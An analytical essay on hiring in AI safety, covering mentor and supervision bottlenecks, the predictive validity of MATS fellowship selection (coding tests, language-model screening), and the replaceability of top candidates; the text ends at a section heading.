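Suppose a research team has money for 15 posts and 300 people apply. Ten of them could work unsupervised and another 60 could do good work with supervision, but the team can supervise only two people. It hires the ten and two of the 60, leaving three posts empty and 288 people rejected. Its managers can truthfully say that they cannot find enough people, even though 58 of those they rejected could have done good work with supervision.

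As long as enough applicants could work with supervision, the number of hires is:

hires = the smaller of (funded posts) and (people who can work alone + places for supervised staff)

The number of applicants does not appear in the formula. The table shows what happens when one thing changes at a time.

| Change to the example | Hires | Empty posts | Capable applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
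| No change | 12 | 3 | 58 |
| 300 more people apply; 60 could work with supervision, none alone | 12 | 3 | 118 |
| The team gets money for five more posts | 12 | 8 | 58 |
| The ten strongest applicants take jobs elsewhere | 2 | 13 | 58 |
| One of the ten becomes a research manager and supervises four people | 15 | 0 | 55 |

In this invented case, adding applicants lengthens the queue and adding money creates more vacancies. Only hiring the research manager reduces both. A real team might instead fill its three empty posts and accept less supervision per person and somewhat worse work.

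Shortages get worse when several employers want the same people. If five such teams recruited from the same 300 applicants, they would have 75 posts to fill. Together they could hire the ten people who need no supervision, and each team could hire two others, for a total of 20. That would leave 55 posts empty while 50 capable people were still looking for work.

Raising pay, employers' usual response to a shortage, helps a single team win experienced people from its rivals but does not quickly create more of them. It is also expensive if existing staff must get the same rise. In an example from 80,000 Hours, an organisation with ten equally paid staff raises salaries by 10% to attract one more person. The ten rises together cost as much as one old salary, so hiring the new person costs about twice the old salary.

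Mentor capacity also limits how fast the whole field can grow. If every experienced researcher trains one newcomer at a time, training takes two years, and nobody leaves, the number of experienced researchers doubles every two years, or grows about 41% a year. If only half of them train anyone, growth falls to about 22% a year.

The public tally of people in the field grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, while completed applications to MATS rose by 52% between the summers of 2025 and 2026. Some of the rise at MATS may reflect its new application process. But if applicants are increasing faster than mentors, the queue will keep growing even if the field expands as fast as it can.

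Individual employers may also do less training than the field needs. A team can spend two years supervising a newcomer and then lose them to another employer, so each team is better off if others do the training. Fellowships partly solve this problem because donors pay for them, but they still need mentors from the same small group of experienced researchers.

### What employers say they cannot find

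The best evidence that supervision is scarce comes from John Teichman's interviews with employers and funders for MATS in late 2025. They said that each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who can set their own research direction and contribute almost immediately.

Employers find it hardest to teach research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and decide what to do next without constant guidance. It is also hard to observe. Some employers told MATS that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish researchers who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision.

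Some teams at larger organisations had enough supervisors to take on more people, but internal headcount rules prevented it. A rejected applicant can't easily tell whether a team lacked a mentor or the budget for another position, but more research managers would not fix a lack of budget.

Teichman calls his report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS also has an interest in the result, since it trains researchers and raises money from donors to train more. But the finding that employers have trouble absorbing junior researchers is more credible because a training programme gains little from reporting it.

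*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), a survey by 80,000 Hours, reports that employers struggled most to find excellent chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Several hiring managers said that one to three years of relevant experience plus a short course or fellowship could be enough for jobs outside technical research.

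The two sets of answers are compatible if what applicants lack depends on the job. A technical team may need someone with years of research experience, while a policy organisation may need someone with less experience but an unusual combination of skills. A European citizen with two years in a ministry and a good understanding of AI could be harder to find than a capable programmer, although neither the policy experience nor the knowledge of AI is rare on its own.

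#### Research managers and security specialists

Research managers help researchers plan their projects, solve problems and finish work, so that senior scientists can spend less time on supervision. MATS employs them in Berkeley and London. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls the lack of them a substantial bottleneck. The job requires some knowledge of safety research as well as management skills, and most people who have that knowledge would rather do research themselves.

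A good research manager does not have to be a great researcher. 80,000 Hours suggests that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do the job well. Employers could therefore relieve some of the shortage by hiring people who aren't applying for research jobs.

Demand for managers seems to rise as organisations grow. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, which draws on 31 interviews for MATS in 2024, sorts people into three types. Iterators run experiments within an existing line of research, connectors develop new lines, and amplifiers manage and communicate. Organisations with fewer than 10 staff mainly wanted iterators, while those with 10 to 30 also prioritised amplifiers. On the podcast Into AI Safety, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd called amplifiers the "low hanging fruit" of field-building.

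AI companies' job postings show strong demand for security specialists, and Żurek found that respondents to a 2023 survey often named them as a group the field needed. She is unsure how long the shortage will last, because AI models are becoming capable at cybersecurity.

#### Senior operations staff and grantmakers

The evidence on senior operations jobs is mostly anecdotal. Żurek interviewed five experienced operations professionals and drew on other unpublished data. She found that organisations want a head of operations or chief of staff with both long experience and a commitment to AI safety, but mostly meet people with only one of these, usually commitment in younger people and experience in older ones. An organisation without a good head of operations may be unable to hire and support more researchers, so one such vacancy can leave several other jobs unfilled.

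Many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, yet according to Żurek almost none meet the employer's expectations. Some employers may not recognise good candidates. In the comments on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), Ben West, who wanted to hire generalists, said it can be particularly hard for them to demonstrate past success.

Grantmakers decide which projects a foundation or fund should pay for. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this for AI safety, and that together they give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total were $300 million, each would handle an average of $5 million to $10 million. According to Żurek, Hazell also says grantmaking teams often leave promising opportunities unfunded because they lack the time to assess them. Some of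 those projects would have created jobs.

Opinions differ on how experienced a grantmaker must be. 80,000 Hours has advised people to become excellent in a field first, but Hazell joined Coefficient Giving soon after graduate school. A grantmaker who spoke to Żurek thought it was usually better to hire a committed young person and give them time to learn. Senior people can often do more good in their existing jobs, and experienced outsiders do not always do well as grantmakers.

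#### How far to trust these reports

Almost all this evidence is employers' opinion, and employers have little reason to admit that they search badly. A better measure would be how often they readvertise a job. The only figures come from Animal Advocacy Careers, which works in a neighbouring movement and published 3,000 job listings between 2021 and 2024. One of its staff wrote in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* that employers reposted 18% of about 380 "high impact" roles and 2.5% of the rest.

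The gap is large, but the comparison is partly circular because needing scarce skills was one reason the organisation counted a job as high-impact. The same figures for all AI safety roles, with the reason for each repost, would be useful.

Evidence is most limited for governance. The few governance employers MATS interviewed said they most lacked people who combined policy knowledge with direct experience of government, because many technically strong candidates did not know how agencies and legislatures work. Żurek found almost no recent public information on what governance organisations need. The hiring-bar model may fit these organisations just as well, but they may instead have enough suitable candidates and too few funded posts.

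### Whether AI reduces the need for junior researchers

Employers told MATS that they expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. One reason they gave is that experienced engineers make better use of AI agents, which can already write large pieces of software. Senior engineers notice and correct poor design in the generated code, whereas juniors more often accept it and build something that others later have to rewrite.

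At the time of the interviews, technical organisations strongly preferred iterators, the people who carry out experiments quickly. But a majority expected connectors, who devise new research directions, to become more valuable within two years. When asked how well the 2024 report's findings had held up, Teichman said he had not formally checked.

Coding agents also lower the engineering barrier to technical research, as Kidd discusses in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. A physicist or philosopher with a good research idea may no longer need years of programming practice to test it. Other applicants benefit too, so the number of qualified applicants could increase without any new jobs.

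The effect of AI agents on hiring depends largely on supervision. If agents can run the routine experiments that a newcomer would have done, a mentor gains less from supervising the newcomer. Experienced staff also have to check the agents' work, which may leave them less time for newcomers. But a newcomer who can get good technical help from an AI system may need less of it from a mentor. In the invented team, the number of supervised places could fall from two to one or rise to four.

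There is no good measure yet of how AI has changed junior hiring in AI safety. On the 80,000 Hours board, jobs that asked for one to four years of experience were among the fastest-growing up to early 2025, but that was before the interviews and before coding agents became so capable. Comparing the share of such jobs before and after 2025 would be a simple first test, though it would miss unadvertised jobs and could not separate the effect of AI from that of a shortage of mentors.

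For now, it seems reasonable to expect less demand for people whose main skill is implementing other people's experiments. There is less reason to expect this for junior researchers as a whole, because employers that stopped hiring them would have fewer experienced researchers a few years later, unless AI systems could replace those too. Governance work may change more slowly because so much of it depends on personal relationships and knowledge of institutions, though AI can draft many of the memos that junior policy staff now write.

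### Whether employers set the bar too high or search too narrowly

Critics say that employers cause much of the shortage themselves. One participant in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* compared the field with technology companies during the pandemic, which hired quickly and trained people who were not a perfect fit. On this view, if the risks from AI are as urgent as these organisations believe, they should do the same, and spend more on any managers or training they lack.

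The usual explanation is that employers want to avoid bad hires. Open Philanthropy's *Our approach to recruiting a strong team* states that the organization would rather lose someone who might have been a good fit than hire without enough information. Small teams have more reason for caution than large companies, because one poor hire hardly matters among 50,000 employees but takes up half the places in a team that can supervise only two newcomers.

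Scarce supervision can make a high bar rational. An employer choosing between a candidate and an empty post should hire if the candidate's chance of success is higher than this:

minimum chance = loss from a bad hire ÷ (gain from a good hire + loss from a bad hire)

If a bad hire does half as much harm as a good hire does good, a 33% chance of success is enough to justify hiring someone. If a bad hire takes up so much of a mentor's time that the harm is twice the good, the minimum rises to 67%, and the employer should reject some applicants who are more likely than not to succeed.

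Critics and employers disagree mainly about how much harm a bad hire does and how much is lost while a post is empty. A person who worked in regulated finance says that firms there accept some bad hires as normal and worry more about vacancies. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years should also place a high value on each month of work. One experienced candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. If the post was empty throughout, the organisation lost eight months of work.

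Employers place a high value on small differences between candidates. According to *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, leaders in a 2024 survey estimated that their first choice was worth a median of $50,000 more than their second for junior posts and $225,000 more for senior ones. A defender of long hiring rounds said that even a slightly worse hire could take up over 60 hours of staff time a year.

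Neither figure is conclusive, and the small chance of a disastrous hire is a better argument for caution. By one participant's count, only seven people answered the survey question. Another participant calculated that the answers, taken literally, imply that a first-choice hire working two-thirds of full time is as valuable as a second choice working full time, which he doubted. Sixty hours is about 3% of one person's working year, far less than the work lost when a post stays empty for several months.

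The complaint that employers search too narrowly has more support. In this year's interviews, five people involved in hiring described questions about values that really tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. Three organisations had trouble judging credentials from outside the community. Several people told one career changer with 20 years in public health that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety.

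Muehlhauser found that 90% of the 58 best performers in Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round had heard of the job through several sources in the organisation's existing networks, and that none had come through cold outreach. The networks may have contained the best people, but he thought one of the work tests might have unduly rewarded familiarity with particular ideas, which would have favoured insiders.

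The disagreement is sharpest over field-building jobs. Żurek wrote that there are almost no pools of experienced candidates outside the AI safety community. A reader called this astounding because environmental, labour and civil rights groups have spent decades organising people, and the Sierra Club has chapters in every US state. Żurek had already told an earlier commenter that such people exist but are hard for employers to find. She also thinks field-builders need detailed knowledge of AI safety that reading groups can't provide.

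How much outsiders need to learn depends on the role. A finance or legal specialist can do the job with little knowledge of AI safety, and the employers in Barnes's survey thought a short course could teach enough for many other roles. For these jobs, it would probably be easier to hire an experienced person and teach them about the field than to wait for someone who already has both the experience and the knowledge. A short course would not be enough for technical research leads, because nobody can teach research taste in a few weeks.

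Some organisations have grown much faster than the talk of limited capacity would suggest. Kairos grew from three staff to 12 this year. According to Żurek, the grantmaking team at Longview Philanthropy grew from four to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled. She guesses that growing any faster might damage quality. None of these teams does technical safety research, so their growth is some evidence that other organisations could hire more operations staff and grantmakers, but weaker evidence that research teams could train more juniors.

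## How accurately programmes pick the best applicants

Nobody sees how rejected applicants would have done, so it is hard to know how often programmes reject the wrong people. The best evidence comes from MATS, which found a weak to moderate link between what it knew about applicants and how mentors later rated those it admitted. At that level of accuracy, a programme with very few places turns away most of its best applicants.

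### A coding test that predicted admission but not performance

The standard measure of how well selection works is predictive validity, the correlation between a score at selection and later performance. A correlation of 1 means the score predicts performance perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than choosing at random.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* uses applicants' scores on CodeSignal, an online coding test, and mentors' ratings of fellows from three cohorts. The test predicted admission fairly well, as measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction.

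| Cohort | Applicants with scores | AUC for admission | Fellows with scores and ratings | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| Summer 2025 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

With so few fellows, each correlation is uncertain by about ±0.25. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of roughly −0.09, with a plausible range from −0.23 to +0.05. Mentors therefore rated fellows with higher coding scores no better than those with lower ones. MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight, which may be right but doesn't follow from these correlations alone.

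### Why a useful test can look useless

MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, and most of them had high scores. Height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players are best, but a team that ignored height when recruiting would soon regret it. Statisticians call this problem range restriction. The correlation among those admitted is:

r among those admitted = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

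Here r is the correlation across all applicants, and u is the spread of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among all applicants. If a programme admits the top 5.7% on one score alone, u is about 0.38. A score that correlates 0.5 with ability among all applicants then correlates only 0.21 among those admitted.

MATS did not admit people on the coding test alone, so fellows with low scores usually had another strength, such as a good research record. This lowers the correlation further.

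The table also includes error in mentors' ratings, which it assumes correlate 0.7 with true ability. In the second row, the whole selection process correlates 0.5 with ability, and the test has the correct weight.

| How the programme uses the test | Correlation with ability, all applicants | Correlation with ability, those admitted | Correlation with ratings, those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| It alone decides who gets in | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
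| It is one part of the decision | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

MATS would need nearly 5,000 fellows to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.04 from zero, but it had 198. The slightly negative pooled result could be chance, or it could mean that MATS gave the test too much weight and so admitted good programmers who were weak in other ways.

The ratings are a rough measure too. Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to its aims. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in each cohort, so mentors seem to form one overall impression and base all four ratings on it. Each mentor also rates only a few fellows, so it is hard to tell whether high ratings reflect good fellows or a generous mentor.

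As a second measure of performance, reviewers grade a research plan that fellows write during the programme. According to MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, these grades correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three cohorts) and hardly at all with whether the fellow later published anything. No selection test could therefore predict both the grades and the mentors' ratings well.

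### What the rest of the application predicted

In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, MATS tried to predict mentors' ratings from everything it had recorded about each applicant. It used the coding score, education and counts of relevant skills, and from Summer 2025 also reviewers' marks for research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation. These explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in ratings in the three cohorts. MATS summarises this as less than 25% in every cohort, but two of the three figures are higher.

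The true share may still be below 25%, because a model with many predictors and few people will fit some patterns that are pure chance. For Summer 2025, nine columns of random numbers would on average explain about 14% of the variance among the 67 fellows. The standard correction for this reduces the three figures to roughly zero, 23% and 12%. MATS found no feature that predicted ratings strongly in all three cohorts, although it considers publication record the most consistent.

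An outside test gave an equally discouraging result. In Summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI set a five-hour engineering task for the MATS research stream they jointly run. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* finds a correlation of only 0.05 between MATS's central shortlisting score and the results of the 87 people who completed the task. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so range restriction applies here as well.

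Some selection errors have nothing to do with an applicant's ability. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, an applicant says that monitoring software cancelled a session without explanation in the middle of a timed test. The applicant could submit the application only because they had also been recording their own screen.

The best applicant may depend on the research stream. MATS found that interpretability streams favoured mathematics and research skills, while streams working on control favoured software engineering and soft skills. A single central score cannot fully match both sets of preferences.

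### Earlier evidence from student fellowships

Two university groups had already tested their own selection of applicants. Both ran introductory effective altruism fellowships, which are short discussion courses much less demanding than a research programme.

Yale's group interviewed applicants, scored them, and later ranked each cohort's fellows by how involved they became. In four cohorts from 2019 and 2020, the correlations between score and later involvement were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. The group had advocated selective fellowships, but it changed its advice and decided to take everyone above a basic standard. But each cohort had at most 17 fellows, so the results were compatible with anything from a strong negative correlation to a strong positive one. Range restriction was a smaller problem in the spring cohorts, because Yale had admitted most of the people it interviewed for them.

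At the London School of Economics (LSE) group, total application scores predicted how well fellows contributed to discussions, but not how much they engaged with the group. Nearly all of this predictive power came from the interviews, in which four to six applicants discussed a question together while an assessor listened. Written answers about altruism, open-mindedness and commitment did not predict the quality of discussion.

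The sample at LSE was also small, but it makes sense that interviews predicted more than written answers, because the interview was very similar to the fellowship itself. A trial task similar to the fellow's future research might likewise predict more than a form or a general coding test. LSE's result only weakly supports that idea, because coordinating an experiment for three months is much harder to imitate in an afternoon than a discussion is.

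### How many of the best applicants are rejected

Even a fairly good selection process makes many mistakes when places are scarce. Suppose a programme has 2,203 applicants and makes 126 offers, as MATS did in Summer 2026, and that the offers go to the 5.7% with the highest scores. Suppose also that scores and true ability both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5.

The top 5.7% score 2.0 standard deviations above the average applicant. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread, and about two-thirds of people fall within one of the average.) Their average ability is:

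average ability of those admitted = correlation × 2.0

If selection scores have a correlation of 0.5 with applicants' true ability, the average accepted applicant is 1.0 standard deviation above the pool's average ability, compared with 2.0 if selection were perfect. In that case, about 74% of the 126 best applicants are rejected.

| Correlation between score and ability | Average ability of those admitted, in standard deviations above the pool | Best 126 who get in | Best 126 who are rejected |
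|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 0 | 7 | 119 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 19 | 107 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 32 | 94 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 51 | 75 |
| 1 (perfect) | 2.0 | 126 | 0 |

The process in the middle row is still well worth running. The average person it admits is better than 84% of applicants, and it admits more than four times as many of the best 126 applicants as a lottery would. But about 16 of the 126 people it admits are below the applicant average.

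Nobody knows the real correlation for any AI safety fellowship. MATS's corrected figures of 23% and 12% correspond to correlations of about 0.5 and 0.35 with mentors' ratings. These come from fellows only, so the correlations across all applicants could be higher. But the correlations for MATS's actual decisions could be lower, because it calculated the best weights for each feature only after making them. A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess, and the programme would reject most of its best applicants even at 0.7.

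### Screening by language models

The language models that screened and marked MATS applications in Summer 2026 also gave each stream recommendations about its applicants. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares 9,143 of these recommendations with the streams' decisions.

| Model's advice | Times given | Stream ranked the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Strong advance | 2,058 | 5.9% |
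| Lean advance | 6,282 | 2.1% |
| Lean reject | 801 | 0.7% |
| Strong reject | 2 | 0% |

MATS points out that the model had recommended 97.7% of the applicants whom streams went on to rank. But the model recommended advancing in 91% of all cases, so random advice given at the same rate would have covered about 91% of the ranked applicants. The model was more useful for distinguishing strong candidates from possible ones. Streams saw its advice before they decided, so some of the agreement may come from mentors following it.

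The central score had more influence, because it determined whose applications mentors read. Among Empirical applicants who reached the mentors, its AUC for predicting who was ranked was 0.68, according to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (10.0 is the Summer 2026 cohort). The AUC for the whole pool was 0.82, but that overstates the score's accuracy, because almost nobody it rejected could be ranked.

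The table in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* shows that mentors ranked 19% of applicants in the lowest tenth of this group, 7% in the second and 30% in the third, compared with 38% in the highest. The lowest three tenths contained 32 of the table's 130 ranked applicants, so a cut-off at the 30th percentile would have removed about a quarter of the people mentors wanted. This contradicts MATS's conclusion that mentors almost never rank applicants from the bottom few tenths, and that a cut-off at the 30th to 40th percentile would exclude nobody with a real chance.

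Some applicants reached the mentors despite failing the central cut. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes 14 whom MATS let through because their coding scores were in the top tenth. Streams ranked five of them (36%), compared with 19% of all the Empirical applicants they reviewed. Another 14 had trained with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who runs his own selection process. Eight of those were ranked, possibly by Nanda himself.

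These 28 people had something else in their favour, so they are weak evidence about the roughly 890 other Empirical applicants who did not make the cut. They do show that the score missed some people mentors wanted. The result also makes the case against the coding test less clear, although being chosen by a mentor is not the same as doing well in the programme.

Human reviewers may judge applicants better than a language model does. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, reviewers' marks explained 16% and 18% of the variance in mentors' ratings in two earlier cohorts, while a language model's counts of each applicant's skills explained 5% and 6%. MATS warns that the comparison is unfair to the model because it leaves out the more detailed marks the model produced in Summer 2026. Mentors have not yet rated enough fellows from that cohort to test those marks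 properly.

Other people who assess applications are more cautious about automation. One grantmaker in effective altruism would insist on personally reading enough of each application to decide on it. Purdue University's undergraduate research programme, which receives thousands of applications a year, has built a tool to help its staff review them. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes the tool's first use.

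An experiment in teacher recruitment gives some reason to question this caution. Letting GPT-4 do all the screening raised hiring success by about 11 percentage points, a relative increase of 73%. When human evaluators used the same model as an assistant, they often overruled it, and hiring did not improve. The result may not carry over to research, since schools have hired many teachers and know roughly what a good one looks like.

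MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detection tool flagged at least one answer from 37% of applicants as AI-written. It flagged 42% to 51% of answers to the questions for the two governance tracks, compared with 33% to 38% for the Empirical track. Streams ranked 5.1% of applicants whose explanation of their research priorities was flagged, and 9.7% of those whose explanation looked human-written. Such tools make mistakes, especially with people who use AI to correct their English. MATS also can't tell whether reviewers penalised AI-written text or those applications were weaker.

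### Whether fellows have improved

How well MATS selects applicants also depends on what it should select for. Its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, said in the discussion of his forum post *AI safety undervalues founders* that the admission bar had risen with every cohort for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum, replied that the typical participant had obviously got worse over the last few cohorts. He claimed half of them could not explain at the end of the programme why AI might threaten humanity's survival, though he allowed that they might be better machine-learning researchers.

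Kidd cited the falling acceptance rate, along with rising mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores. Habryka thought the acceptance rate supported his own view. More competition gives applicants more reason to work on whatever the programme measures, which makes those measures less reliable, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

None of Kidd's evidence settles the question. Acceptance rates can fall because more weak candidates apply. Coding scores had no visible link with performance, and average mentor ratings were flat from Summer 2024 to Winter 2025–26. Job placements are better evidence, but they depend on how many employers are hiring and what they want.

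Habryka's evidence was his own impression, and Kidd said his own experience of the fellows was different. A participant in two cohorts about two years apart thought Habryka's claim was "somewhat true", but that most fellows were very concerned about the risk. This participant guessed that quality had fallen slightly, though the earlier cohort had both more exceptional people and more very incompetent ones. If a few exceptional fellows produce most of the valuable work, the programme could become less useful even while average ratings stayed flat.

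Habryka suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted little besides machine-learning skill. Kidd said this was basically correct and saw it as an advantage, since many good mentors believe fellows can learn strategy on the job. Habryka agreed that they often can, but was pessimistic about recruiting people who don't seem to care deeply about the risks.

MATS's own figures partly support Habryka. In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores tended to receive lower marks for commitment to AI safety's aims, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. The pooled correlation is about −0.25, which is unlikely to be due to chance. If MATS admits people who are strong in either respect, the two will be negatively correlated among fellows even if they are unrelated among applicants, so the result doesn't mean that good programmers in general care less about AI risk.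 But it suggests that giving more weight to coding scores would tend to produce less committed cohorts.

Any decline in commitment may come mainly from a change in who applies rather than from selection. Another commenter pointed out that the first cohorts could draw on people who had been interested in AI safety for years. Most of those people have since applied, so larger cohorts must include more newcomers.

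### What one rejection tells an applicant

One rejection is weak evidence about ability. In the worked example with a correlation of 0.5, a randomly chosen applicant has a 5.7% chance of being among the best 126, and a rejection lowers that chance to 4.5%. For someone who had good reason to think their chance was 50%, a rejection lowers it to about 44%.

Several rejections are more informative than one, but not in proportion to their number. If five programmes made independent mistakes, five rejections would reduce that 50% to about 22%. But programmes often look at the same CV, references and coding score, so they tend to repeat one another's mistakes. Five rejections for the same missing skill may be weak evidence of how good a researcher someone could become.

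The stage at which an applicant was rejected also matters. Applicants who failed MATS's central cut in Summer 2026 learned mainly how a language model had scored their written materials, while those whom a stream ranked but did not choose had persuaded a mentor and missed out only because there were too few places.

Applicants often can't tell which of these happened. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons*, whose author collected letters from 26 organisations, argues that people who came close should get a separate letter explaining the decision. The author concedes that understaffed organisations can't always write individual feedback. Without feedback, the stage an applicant reached is usually the best clue to how close they came.

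## How much one more applicant adds in a crowded field

When hundreds of people apply for one post in AI safety, the person hired sometimes makes almost no difference, because someone else would have done the job, but for other posts the difference is large. It depends on how good the next candidate is, whether the post would otherwise have stayed empty, and what the people who miss out do instead.

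### The replaceability argument

A person's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if they take a post and what would have happened otherwise. The replaceability argument claims that this difference is small in competitive jobs:

1. If this person turned the post down, the employer would hire someone else.
2. The next candidate would do the job nearly as well.
3. The next candidate, having missed the post, does nothing equally valuable elsewhere.
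4. Taking the post therefore adds little.

80,000 Hours popularized the argument with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations but adds fewer than 100 saved lives, because another surgeon would have saved many of the same patients. *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (MacAskill, 2014) lists replaceability among four reasons to compare charity work with taking a well-paid, morally neutral job and donating. A charity can usually find another employee, but the donations would probably not have happened otherwise.

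80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) withdrew the simplest version of the replaceability argument. The argument shows that a person's true impact is less than it appears, but not how much less, and half of a large impact is still large. A hire may still add a lot if the employer would find nobody else at the same salary, if the top candidate is much better than the next, or if the next candidate does good work somewhere else. 80,000 Hours apologised for sometimes suggesting that direct impact is typically near zero, which may have put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

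Economists treat replaceability as a question of elasticity, as the reference site Effective Altruism Concepts points out. An elasticity here is the percentage change in the number of workers that employers want, or that are willing to work, when pay changes by 1%. One more willing worker pushes pay down slightly, so employers hire a little more and some other workers leave:

extra people employed = elasticity of demand ÷ (elasticity of demand + elasticity of supply)

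If the two elasticities are equal, one more willing worker adds half a job. The formula suits a large profession such as medicine better than AI safety, where an employer is unlikely to cut the salary because a hundredth person applied.

### How far the best applicant stands above the second

Suppose an employer has one post and can measure ability perfectly, and ability follows a bell curve (a normal distribution). The expected ability of the k-th best of n applicants, in standard deviations above the average, is roughly:

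ability of k-th best ≈ Φ⁻¹((n − k + 0.625) ÷ (n + 0.25))

Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the population into the level of ability that this share falls below. *Expected k highest value from n Gaussian draws* (Molas, 2023) compared this approximation, known as Blom's formula, with simulated draws and found that it worked well. For 100 applicants, the formula gives 2.50 for the best and 2.14 for the second, a gap of 0.36. With 10 applicants the gap is 0.54, so under a bell curve the best applicant becomes easier to replace as more people apply.

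Other distributions give the opposite result. The table shows the expected gap between the best and second-best applicant, in standard deviations of each distribution.

| Applicants | Normal | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 5.2 |

Under an exponential distribution, the share of people above a given level falls by the same proportion with each step up, so the best applicant's lead over the second best does not depend, on average, on how many apply. The Pareto distribution has a longer tail. In the version used here (exponent 3), doubling the level cuts the number of people who reach it to an eighth. A larger pool is more likely to include someone exceptional, and the best applicant's average lead grows with the size of the pool.

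80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) found the same split by simulation. It compared a normal distribution of ability with a log-normal one, in which the logarithm of ability follows a bell curve. When the standard deviation of that logarithm was 0.4, the gap stayed constant as the pool grew. When it was larger, the gap widened. At 0.4, someone one standard deviation above the median is about one and a half times as productive as the median applicant, which doesn't seem an extreme spread for research.

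Nobody has measured how output is distributed among AI safety applicants. 80,000 Hours had seen evidence that output is normally distributed even in complex jobs such as medicine, but suspected a long tail in academic research, where a few papers receive most of the citations. Citations probably exaggerate differences in quality. Applicants for any one job also vary less than the population, because people who would be terrible at it rarely apply and the most accomplished look for something more senior. Mentors' ratings of MATS fellows can't show whether there is a long tail, because on a scale that stops at 10, no score can be five times as high as a 7.

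Imperfect selection shrinks every gap in the table. If the employer's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true ability and both follow a bell curve, the top scorer among 100 applicants is on average 0.18 standard deviations better than the runner-up, compared with 0.36 under perfect selection. 80,000 Hours also found smaller gaps when it multiplied each applicant's true productivity by a random error that typically ranged from 0.4 to 2.2.

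A larger pool also makes it harder to be the best applicant at all. Under a bell curve, a 10% chance of being the best requires an ability about 0.75 standard deviations above average with 10 applicants, 2.0 with 100 and 2.8 with 1,000. (80,000 Hours gives 1 standard deviation for 10 applicants, but at that level the chance is about 21%.)

### What employers say their first choice is worth

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked leaders of effective altruism organisations to imagine a typical hiring round and say how much money they would need to receive to be indifferent between their first and second choices, and how much to be indifferent about leaving the post empty.

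| Average answer | Junior post | Senior post |
|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of second | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| First choice instead of an empty post | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| First figure as a share of the second | 33% | 31% |

On these averages, a top candidate adds about a third of what the post is worth, even if the employer would otherwise hire the runner-up. That is much more than the replaceability argument implies. A few very high answers pull the averages up, and the median answers to the first question were about half as high as the averages.

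The survey had 25 respondents. The critic who counted seven seems to have meant a separate, shortened version that Rethink Priorities sent to other organisations. But 25 is still few, their answers typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and some found the questions too difficult. They worked for organisations that support the effective altruism movement, so a technical research team might answer very differently. Rethink Priorities also didn't specify in its question whether the organisation would keep the unspent salary of an empty post, which could change the second row a lot.

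The answers also imply a surprisingly wide spread of ability. If ability followed a bell curve and employers selected perfectly from 100 applicants, the best two would differ by about 0.36 standard deviations, and that gap would have to account for a third of the post's value. One standard deviation of ability would then be worth about 90% as much as having anyone in the post. Either ability in these jobs has a long tail, or employers overestimate how much better their first choice is. Overestimation seems likely, because employers rarely find out how the runner-up would have done.

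### When the programme has 126 places

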